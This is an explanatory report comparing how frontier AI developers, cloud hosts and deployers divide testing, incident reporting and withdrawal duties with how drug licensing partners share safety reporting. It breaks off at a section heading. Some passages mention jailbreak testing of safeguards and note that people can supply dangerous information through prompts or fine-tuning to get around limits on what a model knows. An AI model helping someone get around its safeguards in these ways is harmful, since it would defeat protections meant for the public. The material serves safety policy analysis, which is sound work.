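# Dividing safety responsibility between frontier model developers and their deployment partners

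## The companies between a frontier model and its users, and the comparison with drug licensing

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model near the limit of what current systems can do, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Many people who use one never deal with the company that trained it. A cloud company may run the model on its own computers, and another business may have built the product the user sees. Each of these companies can do only part of the safety work, so they need some way of dividing it.

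The three most important duties are testing the model before release, reporting incidents, and keeping the ability to withdraw the model or roll it back. An incident is an event in which a model's behaviour or misuse caused serious harm or could have done so. Withdrawing a model ends access to it, while rolling it back replaces it with an earlier or safer version.

When one drug company develops a medicine and another sells it, they too must divide responsibility for safety. They do so in written agreements, under rules that bind both companies. This makes drug licensing a useful comparison for AI, despite important differences.

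### Who is in the chain

The *developer* trains the model and decides on its versions and built-in safeguards. A *cloud host* offers another firm's model on its own platform, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Microsoft with Foundry. A *deployer* puts the model into a product or service that it offers to *users*. "Deployment partner" covers both the host and the deployer. One company can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, develops GPT and also deploys it in ChatGPT.

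The law sometimes uses these words differently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the EU's AI Act calls the developer of an AI system the "provider", and that its "deployer" is the person or firm that Reed and colleagues call the user. So under the Act, a hospital that buys an AI tool is a deployer, and the firm that built the tool is a provider. Reed and colleagues also add the role of recipient, someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. A patient is often a recipient.

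They mainly argue that no company in the chain has all the relevant information. Developers know the limitations and known failure modes of their models, but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. Users know their own purposes best but may never hear of flaws that someone earlier in the chain found. Commercial confidentiality explains some of these gaps. In other cases, a company does not know that it has created a risk, or the risk arises from combining two companies' technologies and appears only in use. Nobody can document that kind of risk before the product is running, which is one reason reporting after release matters as well as testing before it.

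### A tool that summarises doctors' notes

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of a company that adapts a general-purpose model to build software for summarising physicians' clinical notes. The model's developer decides on training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation. The notes company decides on clinical validation, fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), human review and error monitoring. The developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the notes company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model. The article is mostly about how a rule for one of these companies changes the other's effort.

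Suppose the notes company now reaches the model through a cloud host, Amazon Bedrock, and sells its tool to hospitals. A summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and the doctor notices and complains. The notes company can compare the summary with the original note, but it may not be able to tell whether its own instructions or the model caused the omission. If the model did, other companies' products probably have the same fault, and the developer is best placed to correct it. Whether the developer hears about the omission depends partly on who runs the model.

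### Three ways to serve a model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer serves the model itself, and the notes company sends requests directly to the developer. The developer can examine the traffic unless the customer has zero data retention, which means nobody stores prompts and outputs after the model answers. It can also deploy a new version, or cut off one customer or all of them. Anthropic temporarily cut off everyone in June 2026, after the US government required it to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time.

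A developer can operate its model even when customers buy access through a cloud company. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers set up Claude in Microsoft's portal and pay through Microsoft's marketplace, but Anthropic operates the service, even when it runs on Microsoft's Azure machines. In that case, text that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays in Azure storage for Anthropic to review. Foundry also follows Anthropic's schedule for retiring old models. For other models that it hosts itself, Microsoft manages the service and processes the prompts and outputs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Claude under both arrangements. According to AWS, Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS operates Bedrock.

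Bedrock is the clearest case of the cloud host serving the model. According to Amazon documentation quoted in an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, the developer delivers its model and Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one for each developer in each region. The developer can't access those accounts, so it can't see the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* also states that developers have no access to these accounts.

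AWS monitors for misuse instead. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may run automated checks and may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not answer its questions. For the Claude Fable models, Anthropic's most capable line on general sale, AWS's *Data retention* adds that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, and that Anthropic does not receive them. AWS keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. If the notes company had built on Opus 4.8, the only records of the missing allergy would be the hospital's and the company's. When customers use Claude on Google's cloud, the retained data likewise stay with Google, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

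The developer still has some control over the host through the terms on which it supplies the model. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to the Fable models on Bedrock, and its *Covered Models* states that the company's policies for these models "follow the model" onto every cloud platform. Anthropic has less direct control over changing or stopping the model. It decides which versions exist, but the running copy is in accounts it cannot enter, so it presumably has to go through AWS to replace that copy or shut it down.

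A deployer can also run the model itself if it has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers publish theirs. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, released the full weights of Kimi K3 a few weeks after Anthropic's June withdrawal. Once the notes company has downloaded such a model, it alone sees the requests. It can also alter the model or switch off its copy, which the developer cannot do. A cloud company that rents out the machines has less control over such a copy than over models on its own platform. AWS describes controls that let an organisation restrict access to the models of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, but these controls do not work on copies that a customer has imported or runs directly on rented servers.

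A developer's control over a model depends on how the model is distributed, so general statements about that control need some care. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers should share responsibility for downstream harms, partly because they "retain the ability to control the systems they release". This is true when the developer serves the model itself, but on Bedrock its control comes mainly from a contract, and it has no control over downloaded weights.

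### How drug companies share a medicine

A company that develops a medicine often licenses another company to sell it in some countries, perhaps because the developer has no sales staff there or no experience with the regulator. The company with legal permission to sell is the *marketing authorisation holder*, and it answers to the local regulator for safety reporting. Patients and doctors tend to report side effects to the local seller. The developer has the trial data and perhaps reports of the same side effect from ten other countries, so each company needs information that the other holds.

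In such a partnership, the licence grants the right to sell the medicine and fixes the territory and the payment. A separate *safety data exchange agreement*, or pharmacovigilance (safety monitoring) agreement, sets out what safety information the partners send each other, how fast, and which of them reports to regulators. According to *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023), from the trade association Medicines for Europe, EU guidance requires a contract of this kind whenever a marketing authorisation holder enters a partnership that directly or indirectly affects its safety monitoring. The contract can be an annex or a clause in the main agreement. The trade association sees no need for one with a firm that only makes the product and occasionally receives a safety report because its name is on the package, since manufacturing rules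 and the firm's own procedures already cover passing such reports on.

The quality agreement covers manufacturing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines it in its 2016 guidance, *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs*. Under that definition, quoted by JD Supra, the agreement should state which party, "the owner or the contract facility or both", carries out each manufacturing task that the rules require. According to ECA Academy's *Finally*, the FDA regards the division of responsibilities and change control (the procedure for agreeing on changes before anyone makes them) as the most critical parts.

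A company cannot sign away a legal duty in a quality agreement. BioPharma Dive's *FDA finalizes quality guidelines for contract manufacturers* describes two cases from the FDA's guidance. In one, a contract manufacturer keeps using faulty equipment. In the other, a manufacturer omits from its batch records that it added reclaimed powder to a drug, and argues that the records meet the terms of its agreement with the drug's owner. The FDA says that in each case both the owner and the manufacturer appear to have broken the rules. The partners can agree on who does a task, but both remain legally responsible if it isn't done properly. A contract between an AI developer and a cloud host is backed by this kind of legal responsibility only where some law already places duties on them.

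The roles in the two industries match in some places and not in others:

| In medicines | In AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Company that developed the medicine | Developer | Well. Both know the product's design and test results better than anyone else. |
| Marketing authorisation holder | No match | The deployer sells the product and the developer controls its versions, but usually no authority has licensed either one and made it answerable for safety reporting in a territory. |
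| Contract manufacturer | Cloud host | In part. Both work from another company's design. A drug manufacturer never sees patients take the medicine, whereas a host handles every request. |
| Generic manufacturer | Deployer that runs open weights | In part. Both can supply the product without the originator, but the generic manufacturer needs its own marketing authorisation. |
| Prescribing doctor | No match | Nobody with a professional duty decides, user by user, whether the model is suitable. |
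| Patient | User, or the person whom the output affects | In part. With the notes tool the doctor is the user and the patient bears the harm. |
| Medicines regulator | No match for most models | Authorities can enforce duties on developers, but most models reach the market without any authority's approval. |

The second row shows the most serious gap. The chain of companies behind the notes tool does not, by default, include one that a regulator can hold to account for safety reports. A medicine always has such a company in each territory, however many partners are involved.

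### Earlier comparisons, and two differences

Calls to borrow from medicines regulation began early in the public debate about these models. In May 2023 the AI researcher Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing that the first priority should be a safety review like the FDA's. The most detailed treatment from that period is *Safe before sale* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and based on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. It found models such as GPT-4 at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel. The Institute wanted regulators to approve a model before release and, in critical or high-risk areas, to approve the application built on it as well. It also wanted developers and deployers to disclose incidents, including near misses, and the law to compel developers, deployers and hosts to restrict,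 suspend or retire a model that proved harmful. It argued that leaving risks to downstream companies would not work, because the risks might have spread by then, with little scope for recall. The proposal is largely about a regulator and its powers, whereas drug licensing also involves contracts by which companies divide duties among themselves.

A regulator authorises a medicine for a stated use, and the trials test that use. Most AI models need no authorisation and have no stated use. The Ada Lovelace Institute recognised this difficulty, noting that the FDA mostly judges safety and efficacy in narrow contexts. According to Wang and colleagues, a test of a single-purpose system has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and other testers can reproduce it. Testers of a general-purpose model have to measure broad capabilities instead, and these measurements often predict performance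 on a real task poorly. A deployer's fine-tuning or prompts can then change the model's behaviour again.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally target uses, whereas the Institute wanted the model itself to need approval. But Wang and colleagues also accept rules for the technology itself when a risk is severe and plausible, comes from the technology, and cannot practically be dealt with by other rules, which narrows the disagreement. The notes tool shows why both levels matter. Because the tool has a stated use, a hospital can test whether it leaves out allergies, but no hospital will test whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon.

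The other difference is that a drug's molecule stays fixed, while developers constantly replace models. A drug's manufacture can change, which is why the FDA cares so much about change control, but the partner goes on selling the substance it licensed. Anthropic lists three versions of Claude Fable in five months, with Fable 5 under June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 under August 31 and Fable 5.2 under November 9. The safeguards around a model can vary too. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners, but adds further safeguards. Deployers also make changes, and once one of them has fine-tuned a model, as Wang and colleagues observe, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original parts to see whose work caused a fault. A hospital that validated the notes tool on Fable 5 in July would have had two newer versions to consider by mid-November,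 and it could not be certain from its July results how either of them handles an allergy.

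## How drug companies divide safety reporting under a licence

When two companies share a medicine, one patient's bad reaction can create reporting duties for both. Suppose a German company develops a heart drug and holds the EU authorisation, while an American company sells it in the US under licence and holds the US approval. A doctor in Ohio phones the American company to report that a patient on the drug has severe liver damage. Both EU and US regulators will want a report, but so far only the American company knows about the case.

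The safety data exchange agreement (SDEA) sets out what the two companies do next. It mainly covers *individual case safety reports*, which are structured reports of one patient's suspected reaction. Under Module VI of the EU's good pharmacovigilance practices, which gives guidance on these reports, an SDEA should be detailed enough for the authorisation holder to meet its reporting deadlines (quoted in Singer, Pileggi and colleagues, *Pharmacovigilance Agreements*, 2023). No regulator supplies a standard form, so companies draft their own and often spend a long time negotiating the deadlines.

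The international standard for these reports is a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the EU edition, *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). The American edition, FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), replaced guidance from 2003.

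### From the doctor's call to the regulator

The American company first checks that it has a reportable case. Under the EMA guideline, a case needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a reaction. "Identifiable" means only that the company can tell a particular person exists, so a patient's age or sex is enough. A message that "a few patients" fell ill does not qualify, and neither does a social media username on its own. The company should keep the doctor's own words and try to obtain whatever is missing. Since either partner might want to ask the doctor for test results, the agreement needs to specify which of them contacts the doctor.

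The missing penicillin allergy in the notes tool's summary would pass a similar test because it involves a known patient, a doctor who complained, a named product and a specific error. Misuse of a model would often fail the test, because the person who sees what the model did may be the one misusing it.

Someone then has to judge whether the reaction is serious and whether it is unexpected. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens life, leads to a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is comparably important medically. It is unexpected if it is missing from the drug's label or is worse than the label describes. For example, under the US rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (section 314.80 of the drug regulations, in the eCFR), the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis.

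Labels differ between countries, so the same reaction can be expected in the EU and unexpected in the US. The partners therefore also need one reference document, the company core safety information, which lists the reactions the company regards as established. Usually one partner maintains it, and the agreement has to ensure that the other learns of changes. Under the EMA guideline, companies still have to check the label in the country concerned to decide whether an individual case is unexpected.

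Whether anyone must assess causation depends on how the company learned of the case. Under the guideline, if a doctor or patient reports a reaction unprompted, the report itself counts as a suspicion that the drug was responsible. The Ohio case was reported this way, so the American company cannot leave it out just because it doubts the connection. If a case comes from a study or another organised programme, someone must assess it, and the company reports it only if the reporter or the authorisation holder sees at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

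Singer and colleagues note that a company may not accept its partner's assessment of a case, or the medical codes the partner assigned, and may want to redo the work. It then needs to receive the case sooner. An agreement that names one company as the assessor is therefore useful only if the other will rely on that company's assessment or has time to check it.

Each company normally reports to the regulators in its own territory, but regulators differ in which cases they require and how quickly. Under the EU directive that Singer and colleagues quote, a marketing authorisation holder must submit serious cases within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90. The US rule in the eCFR sets a 15-day limit only for cases that are both serious and unexpected. Other US cases go into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annually.

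If the Ohio patient had a serious reaction that both labels already mention, the American company could wait for its next periodic report, but the German company would still face a 15-day deadline. The American company must therefore pass the case on in time for the German company to meet that deadline, even though its own regulator doesn't set one. An SDEA that only required each partner to pass on what it had to report at home would leave the other partner without some of the cases it needs.

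The agreement also specifies which company keeps the global safety database, which combines cases from every territory. According to DDReg Pharma, which sells regulatory services to drug companies, the agreement should also cover the format and frequency of data transfers, how the partners check their records against each other, and what happens to the database if the licence ends. If the German company keeps the database, the American company will still need its old cases to interpret new ones after the licence ends.

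This arrangement often produces duplicate reports. The Ohio doctor might report to both the American company and the FDA, the patient might report too, and a journal article about the case might later reach both partners. The EMA guideline gives similar examples and warns that duplicates make new risks harder to detect. Partners reduce duplicates by agreeing on one company to submit each report in a given territory, and by attaching the identification numbers that others already use for the case. They still have to compare details, because two accounts of one patient rarely match exactly.

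### The authorisation holder stays responsible

As with manufacturing, an authorisation holder can delegate almost any of this work but remains responsible for the result. Under the EMA guideline, the holder remains "ultimately responsible" for reporting on time, whatever agreement it has made. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA (2018), takes the same position in a guide for companies that outsource safety work, and adds that UK penalties fall on the holder. The MHRA does not settle contract disputes between companies. If a partner breaks the agreement and a report arrives late, the holder may have a claim against the partner, but it still has to answer to the inspectors.

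In the example, each company is answerable in its own territory. The German company could also let a partner submit reports to a regulator on its behalf. Singer and colleagues point out that a holder who does this may want to approve each report first, which takes up some of the time before the same deadline. Delegation can therefore reduce the holder's work without making reporting any faster.

American law also places a duty directly on some partners. Under the eCFR rule, a manufacturer, packer or distributor named on the label must report serious, unexpected cases within 15 days, even if another company holds the approval. To avoid duplicates, it can instead send all its serious cases to the approval holder within five calendar days of receiving them. It must keep a copy of each report and record when it received the case and when it passed it on. The approval holder, which knows the label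 best, then judges whether each reaction is unexpected, so the partner does not have to. If the approval holder fails to keep records or make reports, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

The EU recently tightened its rules on what a holder's contracts must contain. Since February 12, 2026, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), a holder that subcontracts safety work must include these terms:

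- a clear description of each party's role and responsibilities
- a duty to exchange safety data, and the method for doing so, where relevant
- arrangements for audits and inspections
- the subcontractor's agreement to undergo audits by the holder and inspections by regulators

Any further subcontract must contain the same terms, and a subcontractor needs the holder's written consent to pass its tasks to another firm. Without this rule, a company the holder does not know about could handle a case.

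The regulation's audit rule covers any subcontracted third party, such as a specialised service provider, that does safety work on behalf of a holder or "in conjunction with" one. That presumably includes a licensing partner for the tasks it takes over. The holder must audit such third parties, with more scrutiny for riskier tasks, and regulators may inspect them even if the contract does not mention inspections. The European Commission wanted to prevent badly drafted contracts from blocking inspections. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator inspect a cloud host's misuse monitoring even if the host's contract with the developer did not provide for it.

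### When the 15 days begin

The deadline runs from *day zero*, the day the rules treat a company as having learned of a case. When two companies are involved, the deadline therefore depends on whose knowledge counts.

Suppose the American company learns of the Ohio case on day 0 and passes it to the German company on day 5. If the German company's 15 days began when the American company heard from the doctor, it has 10 days left to enter the case, check the assessment and submit a report. If the clock restarts when the German company receives the case, it has the full 15 days, and the EU regulator may not hear until day 20. Restarting the clock adds more delay when more companies are involved. If two companies each keep a case for five days before passing it on, a third has until day 15 on the original clock, or until day 25 if the clock restarts each time.

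| Rule | Whose knowledge starts the clock | Last day to submit a 15-day report if a partner passes on the case on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ICH guideline | The holder's, or that of a partner acting for it | Day 15 |
| US rule, when a distributor sends the case to the applicant | The applicant's | Day 20 |
| Japan, as Singer and colleagues describe it | The Japanese company's | Day 20 |

Under the EMA guideline, the reporting clock starts when any of the holder's personnel has enough information to meet the four conditions for a case. "Personnel" includes service providers and "other contractual partners" who act on the holder's behalf, so a call centre's knowledge counts as the holder's own. The wording is less clear about a licensee with its own authorisation, which may be acting for itself. But Singer and colleagues report that countries other than Japan continue to count from the day the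 first partner received the case, and that companies generally set their timelines to meet the strictest rule that applies to them. The German company would therefore be wise to plan for day 15.

The guideline allows regional exceptions, which in the EU still come from Module VI. EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) brought the guideline into effect on March 18, 2026, with a transition period to September 18, but kept the current Module VI in force until a revision is ready. *ICH E2D and ICH E2B updates* (van Haren, Touraille and Paternoster-Howe, 2025) reported that regulators aimed to consult on that revision at the end of 2026.

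The 20 days in the American row come from the wording of the eCFR rule, which gives the distributor five days from when it receives the information and the applicant 15 days from "initial receipt of the information by the applicant". The extra time most clearly applies to a distributor named on the label, which has its own legal duty to report. If a call centre only answers the phone for the applicant, its knowledge would count as the applicant's under the ICH guideline, and the clock would not restart when the applicant heard from it.

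With a single clock, any delay by the first company leaves the second less time for a proper assessment, and the second can miss its deadline through no fault of its own. The EMA guideline therefore tells partners to keep the exchange period as short as possible. With a restart, the receiving company loses no time when its partner is slow, so something else has to limit the delay. In the US, the five-day rule limits it for distributors.

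New information can start another reporting clock. If the Ohio doctor sends a biopsy result three weeks later, the company has a new day zero for a follow-up report. If a case first looked minor but the patient later goes into hospital, the 15 days run from the day the company learns of that. Partners therefore have to exchange updates as promptly as first reports. A correction the company makes after checking its own records does not start a new clock.

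### What timelines companies agree

There was little evidence on what companies put in these agreements until Singer and colleagues surveyed the members of TransCelerate, an industry consortium. They asked 20 drug companies for the timelines in up to 30 agreements each, and 18 replied with details of 378 agreements. Singer and colleagues believe it was the first survey of its kind.

Timelines for clinical trials were fairly uniform. For deaths and life-threatening events that someone had linked to the drug, 79% of agreements had the partners exchange reports on day 4 or 5. The figure was the same whether the surveyed company was sending or receiving reports, based on about 245 agreements in each case. The company running a trial generally has seven days to tell regulators about such a case if the reaction was unexpected. If those seven days don't restart when the report is passed on, the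 receiving partner has two or three days left. For other serious trial cases linked to the drug, most agreements set the exchange on day 8, 9 or 10.

At least five companies had one or more agreements under which partners exchanged fatal or life-threatening trial cases on day 7. If the seven-day reporting limit still ran from the original day zero, a receiving partner responsible for reporting would have to do so the same day. Perhaps the sender was responsible for reporting in those partnerships, or the clock restarted when the partner received the case. The survey did not ask how companies defined day zero, so its results cannot show whether either explanation is correct.

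For medicines already on the market, agreed times for exchanging serious cases ranged from day 1 to day 30, and for non-serious cases from day 1 to day 60. These ranges include only days that at least five companies used, so the full spread may be wider. A 30-day exchange may still be compatible with a 15-day reporting deadline, because the survey grouped together cases with and without a suspected link to the drug, and cases from organised programmes with no suspected link may not need a rapid report.

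Singer and colleagues suggest that trial rules are more uniform across countries, while partnerships for marketed drugs vary more. A distributor with no reporting duty of its own often gets a short deadline so that the holder has time to act. Two holders in different territories each need the other's cases and may disagree about what counts as serious. Medicines for Europe describes another arrangement for off-patent drugs, in which the licensor makes the product and sells its registration documents to the licensee. The group considers this very different from a licence for an innovative drug.

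The survey is good evidence that partners write specific deadlines into their contracts, but it recorded only the agreed times, so it doesn't show whether partners meet them. Singer and colleagues also did not collect data on territories, product types or the details of each partnership, and they acknowledge that one or a few companies could have influenced the totals. All the companies belonged to a consortium that works on safety agreements, so smaller and less organised firms may do worse.

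### How the division fails

MHRA inspections revealed some of what the survey could not. Inspectors found that holders' written agreements sometimes lacked the detail they needed to manage outsourced safety work. Some service providers had failed to do what they promised, and some holders had made the work difficult, for instance by not supplying what the provider needed. The regulator could trace reporting failures to missing detail in a contract, too few staff or weak supervision.

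Inspectors found particular problems with moving data. When a holder changes provider, its safety database has to move too, and some companies had not planned well enough to be sure that the records were complete when they needed them. This led to late case reports and faulty searches for new risks. The MHRA recommended that contracts provide for a transition period and guarantee the holder access to its data after the relationship ends. It also suggested that holders keep copies of records that only the provider would otherwise have.

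One provider can serve many holders, so a single weakness may affect all of them. The MHRA asks providers to check whether a fault found at one client also affects others. It also recommends that contracts require providers to share relevant, anonymised inspection findings. A cloud host that monitors misuse for many deployers is in much the same position.

These findings are limited as evidence about licensing, because the MHRA gives no counts and its guide is mainly about service providers. The MHRA even suggests that standard templates might work well between licensing partners, whose arrangements vary less. The guide shows that weak contracts can cause reporting failures, but not how often this happens under a licence.

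A company can also fail to assess reports it already has. In 2012 the EU opened an inquiry into the Swiss company Roche after UK inspectors found that it had not assessed reports from a patient support programme in the US. These programmes help people take their medicine, and staff who speak to patients regularly will hear about illnesses and deaths, many of them unrelated to the drug. Someone has to decide which ones might be reactions to it. Roche ran the programme for its own medicines, so a faster exchange with a licensing partner would not have solved the problem.

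The EMA edition of the revised ICH guideline requires a holder to assess whether the drug may have caused any event it learns of through such a programme. If another firm runs the programme, the contract must oblige that firm to pass reports on. The EMA strategy also gave holders until September 18, 2026, to document how they collect and handle suspected reactions from each programme without a formal study protocol, including programmes already under way.

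## Who tests a model before release

Someone has to decide whether a product is safe enough to release before people start using it and safety reports come in. For a medicine, that decision rests largely on clinical trials of the substance patients will take. But hosts and deployers add to or change a frontier model before it reaches users, so the developer's tests of the model do not cover the product a hospital buys.

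### Capabilities, safeguards and the finished product

A model's *dangerous capabilities*, its *safeguards*, and the *finished product* each need their own tests. Dangerous capabilities are the harmful things the model could do for someone determined to misuse it, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Safeguards make those capabilities harder to reach. They include training the model to refuse, and safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that block requests or outputs that look dangerous. The finished product is the model plus everything the deployer has built around it, in the setting where people use it.

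*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. Under its rule for dividing work, a company is responsible for a safety task if it has the information, the ability or the opportunity to develop the ability to do it usefully, or has substantially more of these than others in the chain. Without the clause about developing the ability, a company could escape a duty by never hiring anyone who could carry it out. The rule can also make two companies responsible for the same task, which helps prevent gaps, though each may then rely on the other's tests.

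Testing for dangerous capabilities falls almost entirely to the developer. Barrett and colleagues assign the developer any test that requires direct access to the model or its training data. A tester looking for weapons knowledge needs a version with the safeguards switched off, and usually only the developer has one. If the notes company asked the ordinary model about pathogens, the model would refuse, and the company could not tell whether the model had the knowledge.

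Responsibility for safeguards is more divided. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, the Forum's members test safeguards one at a time to find weak components, and together because components that work alone can fail in combination. The results can depend heavily on how closely the test resembles real use, including speed limits and the tools available to an attacker. On Bedrock, AWS controls some of those conditions and runs its own misuse checks. The Berkeley profile doesn't list a cloud host's duties separately, but its rule would make AWS responsible for testing those checks, since no other company can. A host can also test the model itself, as Amazon did with Claude Fable 5.

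Under the same rule, downstream companies define the context of their application and assess the risks in that context. Only the notes company knows all the instructions it gives the model, and only the hospital knows what its doctors' notes look like. The table applies the rule to the notes tool, which uses Claude on Bedrock. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

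| Test | Who runs it | Who sees the result | Who can block the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone build a biological weapon? | Anthropic, perhaps with outside evaluators | Anthropic, and the EU's AI Office if Anthropic follows the EU code of practice. Others see what Anthropic publishes. | Anthropic, for every product built on the model |
| Do the model's refusals and classifiers withstand jailbreaks? | Anthropic | As above | Anthropic |
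| Do the host's misuse checks work? | AWS | AWS | AWS, for access through Bedrock |
| Does the tool leave allergies out of summaries? | Notes company | Notes company, and the hospital if their contract provides for it | Notes company |
| Does the tool work with this hospital's records and staff? | Hospital and notes company | Both | Hospital, for its own staff |
| Has the notes company's fine-tuning weakened the safeguards? | Notes company, if anyone | Notes company | Notes company |

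The hospital is the only organisation in the last column that is not selling anything, and it knows the least about the model. A regulator might also have a say if the tool legally counts as a medical device.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, also leaves the release decision with the developer. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter* (copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit), a developer that signs the code agrees to release a model only if it judges the systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks from the most capable models) acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. The developer must justify its decision to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, by the time of release, but does not need the office's permission. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good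 faith can send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

### What the developer hands over

When a company licenses a medicine for a new territory, it passes on its trial, laboratory and manufacturing data, which the licensee needs to get the medicine authorised. The licensee's regulator may still ask for a local study, called a *bridging study*. Patients there may break down the drug differently or take it alongside other treatments, so a dose that worked in Germany could be wrong in Japan. A bridging study is usually smaller than the original trials because it only checks whether their results carry over.

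An equivalent handover to the notes company would contain:

- the developer's test results, with the exact model version and the safeguards that were active
- known weaknesses in ordinary tasks, such as losing details from long documents
- changes a deployer might make that could weaken the safeguards
- tests that the deployer can rerun on its own product

In its local study, the notes company would then test the tool on notes from the hospital that wants to buy it. The company would not need the details of the weapons tests, which might help an attacker, but it would need to know that the developer had run them, on which version, and what the developer concluded.

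EU law requires part of this handover. Under *Article 53* of the AI Act, a developer must give companies that build its model into their systems enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own legal duties, though it may protect trade secrets. The notes company, a provider in the Act's terms, is entitled to this information under the article, but the hospital is not.

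The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum information a developer must give companies that integrate its model. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and what a company needs to integrate it. The developer must also describe the data it used for training, testing and validation, where applicable. The list does not include test results. Article 53 requires the developer to document its evaluation results for the AI Office and national authorities, which can ask to see them.

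A licensee in the drug industry would find this odd, because it would know where the trial patients came from but not how they fared. The requirement for "a good understanding" may still oblige a developer to disclose some results, and the code of practice gives deployers a way to ask. According to Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories must provide additional information that a downstream company needs for that understanding or to meet its legal duties. They have 14 days to respond, barring exceptional circumstances, and can still cite trade secrets.

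Suppose the notes company asks how often the model drops items from documents of more than 50 pages. If Anthropic has measured this, the company has a good case for getting the figure. If not, Article 53 does not require Anthropic to run the test, so the notes company would have to run it, probably at the same time as dozens of other companies with similar products.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, according to its *General FAQ*, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. Developers that release a model's weights publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the Article 53 documentation duties unless the model presents systemic risk. A deployer that downloads a smaller open model may therefore receive no formal documentation from its developer.

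Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, widen the knowledge gaps between companies in the AI supply chain. They also argue that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility spread across several companies. Even with an accurate account of the model, a deployer may not know what an agent will do with the tools and permissions the deployer gives it.

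### How far model tests predict the product's behaviour

Few researchers seem to have measured how closely a frontier model's test results match the behaviour of products built on it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) offers a conceptual argument rather than measurements. A product contains many components, such as filters, stored user preferences and databases that supply extra text, and different companies control them. One component's output becomes another's input, so a small error can grow or disappear along the way. Neumann and Singh call this chain of interactions a *cascade*.

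In one illustration, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace chatbot for mental health support. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The chatbot's model receives that classification and writes a response suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this unwarranted escalation, because the model responded sensibly to the information it received.

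Neumann and Singh invented this case, so it doesn't show how often products fail this way. But the notes tool could easily fail in the same way. Suppose it shortens old records to fit the model's input limit and removes a ten-year-old entry about a penicillin allergy. The model would then accurately summarise a record that doesn't mention the allergy. Anthropic's tests of summarising would still be correct, and the notes company would miss the fault if it tested only short records.

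Testing the whole product on long records would reveal the omission but not its cause. To find the cause, the notes company would have to save each component's inputs and outputs. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine the interactions between components in addition to testing models.

Even a test of the whole product may not predict how it will perform in another setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. The business lost money at first, but did much better when Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models and a second AI agent as "CEO". The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is only one case, but since the system was the same, the new setting and its users presumably caused the difference.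 Similarly, a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that a product will work well at another with different records and practices.

Results on dangerous capabilities should carry over better from a model to products built on it. If thorough tests find that a model cannot help build a weapon even with its safeguards off, a summarising tool built on it probably cannot either, unless the deployer adds the missing knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people can supply dangerous information in a prompt or through fine-tuning to get around attempts to limit what a model knows.

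### When the deployer changes the model

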